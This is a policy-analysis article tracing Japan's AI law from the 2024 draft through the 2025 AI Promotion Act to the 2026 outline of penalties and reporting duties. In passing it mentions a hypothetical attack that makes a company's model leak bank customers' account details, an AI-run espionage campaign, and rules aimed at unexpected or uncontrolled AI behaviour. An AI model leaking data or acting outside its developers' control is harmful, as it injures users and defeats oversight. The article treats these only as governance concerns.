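Ishiba told the ministers on the same day to prepare a bill. Officials already had much of its structure. An outline of the bill that the Cabinet Office wrote for the government's legal drafting office, also in December 2024, provided for basic principles, general responsibilities, a national plan and a headquarters. The public consultation on the interim report ran from 27 December to 23 January.

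It drew 4,557 comments, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Roughly 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 of them, mostly about subjects such as disinformation and regulation. Another 340 came from 38 organisations, many of which asked the government not to make investigations and certification excessive.

The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, opposed penalties in its *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* because they might discourage research, but it accepted that the government needed ways to investigate malicious companies. It also wanted a clear threshold for investigations so that responsible businesses would not face unnecessary demands.

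Officials added material on subjects such as retraining workers and labelling AI-generated content, but told the experts that the substance had not changed. The Council and the study group approved the final report on 4 February 2025. The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), and the lower house passed it on 24 April, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Diet completed its passage in May, and the Act came fully into force in September, according to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*.

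### How the Act compares with the 2024 draft

The official English version of the Act, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles, ten of them about the new headquarters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes the Act as a "fundamental law", a statute that sets principles and national policy rather than detailed rules for private companies. The 2024 draft also had "basic law" in its tentative title, but the draft combined general policy with enforceable duties.

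| Subject | 2024 draft | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The state names developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose | No designation of frontier developers |
| Organisational duties | Seven duties on testing, security, disclosure and related matters | General responsibilities, with government guidelines for companies to follow voluntarily |
| Reporting | Regular reports to the state or a third party such as AISI | No regular reports, though the government can ask for information |
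| Inspection | Officials can inspect premises after a breach or an incident | No power to inspect premises |
| Penalties | Administrative fines and criminal penalties, with the amounts undecided | None |
| Investigation and advice | The state reviews reports, demands information and requires corrections | Under Article 16, the state investigates and gives guidance and advice |
| Cooperation | Designated developers have to meet binding duties and answer demands for information | Businesses have a general duty to cooperate, without a penalty for refusing |
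| Central headquarters | A stronger AISI, but the main focus is on developers | A headquarters led by the prime minister, with every Cabinet minister as a member |

The headquarters is based more on the party's 2023 White Paper, which proposed a command post, than on the 2024 draft. It also has far more authority than the purely advisory AI Strategy Council. The study group wanted a statutory body partly so that the body could formally ask other ministries to cooperate.

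The Act still reflects the drafters' concern about missing information, but more weakly. JD Supra's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* describes a general obligation on companies to cooperate, with no material penalty for failing to comply. The Act's general responsibilities are much less precise than the duties in the 2024 draft, but they also apply to businesses that use AI, whereas the draft covered only a few large developers.

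### What Article 16 allows after a serious incident

Suppose again that criminals make an American company's model reveal the account details of Japanese bank customers. Under Article 16, the government could investigate, ask the developer and the banks what had happened, and advise them on preventing another attack. It could also publish what it learned. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may name a company when it considers this necessary.

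Bad publicity could be expensive for a large developer with many Japanese customers. The study group also suggested approaching foreign companies through their Japanese branches or representatives. But if the developer refused to help, officials could not use the Act to enter its offices, order it to fix the model or fine it. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or banking, which might give them more power over the banks than over the developer.

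The Act also does not require the developer to report the attack, so Japanese officials might still learn about it later than their Western counterparts, as the volunteers had feared.

Some of the government's advisers saw an advantage in the lack of penalties. After the Act passed, a Council member argued that authorities with strong penalties often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, and that without the threat of punishment, officials could begin investigating sooner and companies could speak more openly, according to the Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Ishiba told the same meeting that the state would need to investigate when AI violated people's rights, and guide or advise businesses where necessary.

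The argument works best for companies that want good relations with the government. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, written before the Act passed, CSIS fellow Hiroki Habuka warned that companies that shared information might be criticised for what they disclosed, while those that refused escaped scrutiny. He wanted officials to use the information to collect good practices rather than to criticise companies, and to limit who could see sensitive material.

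### Which explanations for the lighter law hold up?

The study group's written reasons closely matched what companies had told it. The group and the companies both feared that regulation would discourage innovation, preferred to rely on existing laws and doubted that size was a good basis for new rules. This does not prove that the companies changed the members' minds, since officials had expressed the same doubt about size in May, but businesses had plainly argued for the approach the group took. At the December joint meeting, a member who urged the government to listen to business praised the draft for giving enough consideration to companies' activities.

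Habuka also attributed the lighter approach to the difficulty of assessing whether an advanced model is safe. ABEJA had made a similar point about red teaming. This difficulty is a good reason not to require a particular test, but a much weaker reason to leave out incident reports, which do not depend on an agreed way of measuring safety.

The timing weakens the case that the change in American policy explains the omission. Habuka cited President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order as one influence, but Trump repealed it in January 2025, after the study group had published its draft. That draft still described Biden's order as part of American policy. Officials updated the passage before February and kept the main proposals. Trump's election in November could have affected the members' thinking earlier, and it did weaken the argument that Japan would be isolated without a frontier model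 law, but the group did not give it as a reason.

Habuka's other political explanation was that the LDP lost its majority in the October 2024 general election, and a divided Diet made ambitious legislation harder to pass. This is plausible, but it too is an inference, and the companies had already argued against new rules in September. Because many people wanted regulation, it is also far from obvious that the opposition would have been less likely to support a stricter bill.

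The government had also never committed to the duties. Habuka described the May 2024 paper as recommending new rules for large foundation models, but in it officials had only asked whether such rules were necessary. Kishida put the same question to the study group in August. When the group proposed a lighter law, ministers did not have to abandon a bill or reverse a Cabinet decision.

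## Has the party tried to restore the missing duties since the Act?

The party has tried only partly and cautiously. In May 2026 it asked the government to consider penalties for companies that ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which lets officials investigate and advise companies but not compel them. It also asked for further study of whether some companies should report on their safety arrangements. It did not ask for the seven duties in the 2024 draft. The government went further that November, when officials outlined an amendment with a duty to take safety measures, a duty to report serious harm, and penalties. In early December they were still preparing the bill.

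### The subcommittee and its advisers

The Liberal Democratic Party's AI proposals after the Act came from the AI/web3 Subcommittee of its digital headquarters. The main one is *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, dated 19 May 2026. It names no chair, though Taira's website carries it. The party lists 26 sessions on AI and related subjects between October 2025 and April 2026. The speakers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

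The subcommittee's working group consisted of seven outside experts. Three of them, Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura, had helped write the 2024 draft. Okada and Ikegai also sat on the government's new expert panel on AI strategy, which Matsuo chaired. Both attended its first meeting in September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

At the panel's meeting on 9 April 2026, Ikegai pointed out that Article 16 relied on voluntary cooperation. Ikegai argued that, as AI became part of the country's infrastructure, the government had to make its guidance and information-gathering more effective, and that the Act itself needed continual improvement. Okada put more weight on making full use of the existing Act, and warned that treating copyright as a simple fight between rights holders and AI companies could hollow out both Japan's content industry and its AI industry. The Cabinet Office's minutes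 record these remarks, and White Paper 2.0 repeats the copyright argument in almost the same words. Similarities between party and government documents in 2026 are weak evidence that one side persuaded the other, because the same people were advising both.

### A stronger AI Safety Institute

The subcommittee's first proposal after the Act concerned AISI and required no new law. In this urgent proposal of 19 December 2025, the LDP proposed that the world's AI developers commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcing or releasing them. AISI would work with other public and private bodies at first and later build its own technical evaluation capacity. It would also sign cooperation agreements with the main developers and strengthen its testing for cybersecurity.

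The party named the British institute as the benchmark for AISI's size and quality. The only figure it gave was a first target of 60 staff, up from 30. Every ministry would send people to AISI, which could pay experts more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office would share responsibility for AISI and help fund it with regular grants.

This was a voluntary substitute for the outside safety testing that the 2024 draft would have made compulsory, since companies could decline to commission AISI. Developers have some reason to commission it if customers or foreign regulators trust its judgement, but that trust depends on AISI first acquiring the expertise.

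Four days later the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which also used the British institute as its benchmark and promised to roughly double AISI's staff immediately. The match is close, but the dates alone don't justify giving the party much credit for it. The Cabinet Office had shown the subcommittee a draft of the plan on 10 December, and in November AISI's director had spoken to the members about strengthening the institute. The party and the government were clearly working on the idea together.

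In April 2026, a Cabinet Office discussion paper turned the plan into a list of tasks. It proposed that AISI test frontier models from companies that had signed cooperation memoranda with it, and that it give technical help to investigations under Article 16. The testing would still depend on agreements with developers.

### The two legal requests of May 2026

In White Paper 2.0, the subcommittee returned to legislation. Japanese governments usually wait for clear evidence of a problem before they draft a law, which in practice can mean waiting for a serious accident. The subcommittee thought AI was changing too quickly for this. It wanted the Diet to review and update statutes in advance, alongside guidelines, and called this approach "responsible agile governance".

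Their examples came from cybersecurity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped a large spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack. In April 2026 the company held back its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws by itself. Both cases support the argument that waiting is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence for any particular legal duty because Anthropic disclosed the danger voluntarily.

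The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to consider effective measures, "including penalties", against malicious businesses that do not comply with requests under Article 16. Its main concern was access to information. American, European and Chinese authorities had wider powers to demand it, and the members, like the drafters in 2024, did not want the Japanese government to have less information than those authorities in an emergency. In the meantime, the party wanted officials to actively use Article 16 as it stood, for example by asking providers of AI services that often produce copies of protected works to explain their training data and safeguards.

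In its other request, the party asked the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether companies that develop or provide AI of high importance as social infrastructure needed to report on their safety arrangements. This revives part of the regular reporting in the 2024 draft, but selects companies by the social importance of their AI rather than by its scale and purpose. Such a test could include a modest model that hospitals or banks depend on and leave out a far more powerful one that few people in Japan use. It would also cover companies that provide AI without developing it.

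In April 2024 the party formally recommended a legal framework for the riskiest models. Two years later it asked officials to "consider" penalties and to "continue" studying reports, and neither request commits the government to a result. The party was more specific about penalties than before, though, because it said what kind of conduct they should punish.

The subcommittee called the volunteers' 2024 draft the foundation of the AI Promotion Act when it introduced the party's request that the government study reporting. The party made that request because the Act had left reporting out, so the description is hard to accept if it refers to the Act's contents. It is more plausible if it means only that the draft helped start a discussion about having an AI law.

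### From a general review to a draft bill

The government had put institutional reform on its agenda before White Paper 2.0 appeared. On 19 December 2025, the day of the party's proposal on AISI, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to expand the Basic Plan by the following summer and to include reform of the rules. A member of one of the working groups that followed argued that the government should take a common approach to companies whose size or influence gave them special responsibilities as part of society's infrastructure. The Cabinet Office published this view in April, a month before the party made its similar request.

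The panel discussed the revised plan on 26 June. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Matsuo announced a new working group on AI institutions, and Onoda promised to review the Act "actively and constantly". The Cabinet Office's draft of the plan contains the same phrase and a promise to use Article 16 more flexibly, but its section on governance proposed no penalties or reporting duties for AI developers. The Cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). At that point the government had accepted the party's general case for revising the law early, but neither of its two specific requests.

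The working group met on 28 October and moved quickly. On 11 November officials presented a first draft, and a week later they circulated a fuller outline, which the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*, described in detail. It listed five matters for the law to cover:

- a duty to take measures against the risks of AI
- a duty to report serious harm, with a power for the state to demand reports
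- powers to recommend and to order safety measures
- penalties for breaching the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for AISI

The officials' main new evidence came from their investigations under Article 16 of the Act, in which some businesses had refused to cooperate. The outline did not identify the businesses or the investigations, so outsiders can't judge how serious the refusals were. Still, the refusals count against the expectation in 2025 that a law without penalties would be enough to get businesses to cooperate. The officials also cited growing fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks and terrorism, and the duties that the EU and California already placed on developers.

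On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Two days later, the Chinese technology site IT Home relayed a Kyodo report that also mentioned mandatory reporting of serious accidents, and penalties for companies that did not comply. Shiozaki, a former secretary general of the AI project team, spoke at the working group's meeting as state minister at the Cabinet Office.

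*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, reports proposed penalties of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) in fines and up to a year in prison, and also mentions on-site inspections. The figures call for caution because neither the outline of 18 November nor Jiji's report gave any amounts.

### Which parts of the 2024 draft have returned

The government's November proposals revive more of the 2024 draft than the party had requested in May.

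| Part of the 2024 draft | Party proposals, December 2025 and May 2026 | Government outline, 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation by scale and purpose of the model | Study reports from companies whose AI is important to social infrastructure | Cover providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety testing, including by outsiders | Developers voluntarily commission AISI before release | A general duty to take safety measures, with no test specified |
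| Sharing information about risks | Consider penalties for ignoring Article 16 requests | Duties to report serious harm and to answer official demands |
| Regular reports on compliance | Keep studying the need for reports on safety arrangements | Not among the five matters |
| Protection of weights and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Encourage secure design, with no legal duty | Not listed separately |
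| Notices to users, publication of capabilities and limits, research on social risks | No request to make these legal duties | Not listed |
| Orders and penalties | Penalties to be considered | Both proposed, with amounts undecided |

The general duty to take safety measures could eventually cover some items the outline does not list, such as protecting model weights, but that depends on rules nobody had yet written.

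On penalties, the officials chose the narrower of the two readings that the 2024 draft had allowed. Under what they called an "indirect" approach, a company that neglected its safety measures would face punishment only if it then defied the state. The list of five matters attached penalties to breaches of the reporting duty, which includes reporting serious harm, but the officials' explanation mentioned only companies that ignore a recommendation or a request for a report. It was therefore unclear whether a company that kept quiet about an accident could be punished before anyone asked about it.

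The scope is also narrow. The officials wanted to cover two kinds of risk where they could seriously disrupt society: misuse of AI in cyberattacks or chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, and unexpected behaviour by AI. The theft of some bank customers' details through a chatbot might not qualify. Foreign companies would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services. A firm that built another company's model into its own product would probably not have the same duties as the model's supplier.

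The party's request for penalties had become a government proposal but not yet a law. The government had not rejected regular reports on safety arrangements, but its outline provided only for reports after serious harm or on demand.

### The case against penalties and reports

The objections changed less than the government's position. In a written statement for the April panel meeting, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC argued that businesses were already improving their own arrangements. The Cabinet Office recorded that Naganuma wanted the government to encourage this and to avoid rules that were excessive or duplicated existing cybersecurity requirements.

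Google made a more detailed case at the working group's hearing on 11 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the company warned against rigid rules for frontier AI and opposed any obligations before release. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. That would reduce the number of reports but deprive officials of warnings about near misses, and the party wanted to act early mainly to avoid waiting for serious damage. The outline of 18 November went beyond Google's limit because it would let the state collect information when serious harm was only likely.

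The Japanese developer SB Intuitions was concerned about trade secrets. It also worried that the rules would be unfair if the state could not enforce them against services run from abroad, because companies in Japan would bear the cost of compliance alone. In response, the officials included foreign providers and promised to protect confidential information, but enforcing the rules against companies with no assets in Japan remained as difficult as under the 2024 draft.

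Industry was divided, however. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months, which is closer to the 2024 draft's regular reporting than anything in the government's outline. It also wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy regulators in several countries. A company that already reports to regulators abroad would find such rules easier to comply with than a smaller rival would.

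The officials accepted part of the critics' case. They wrote that regulating the development and use of AI in themselves would be inappropriate, and that existing laws and guidelines should remain the main response to AI's risks. They also promised clear criteria, but had not yet set the most important one, the capability level at which the duties would begin. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training uses 10²⁵ operations, and the Californian law starts at 10²⁶. According to a Kyodo report relayed in IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year.
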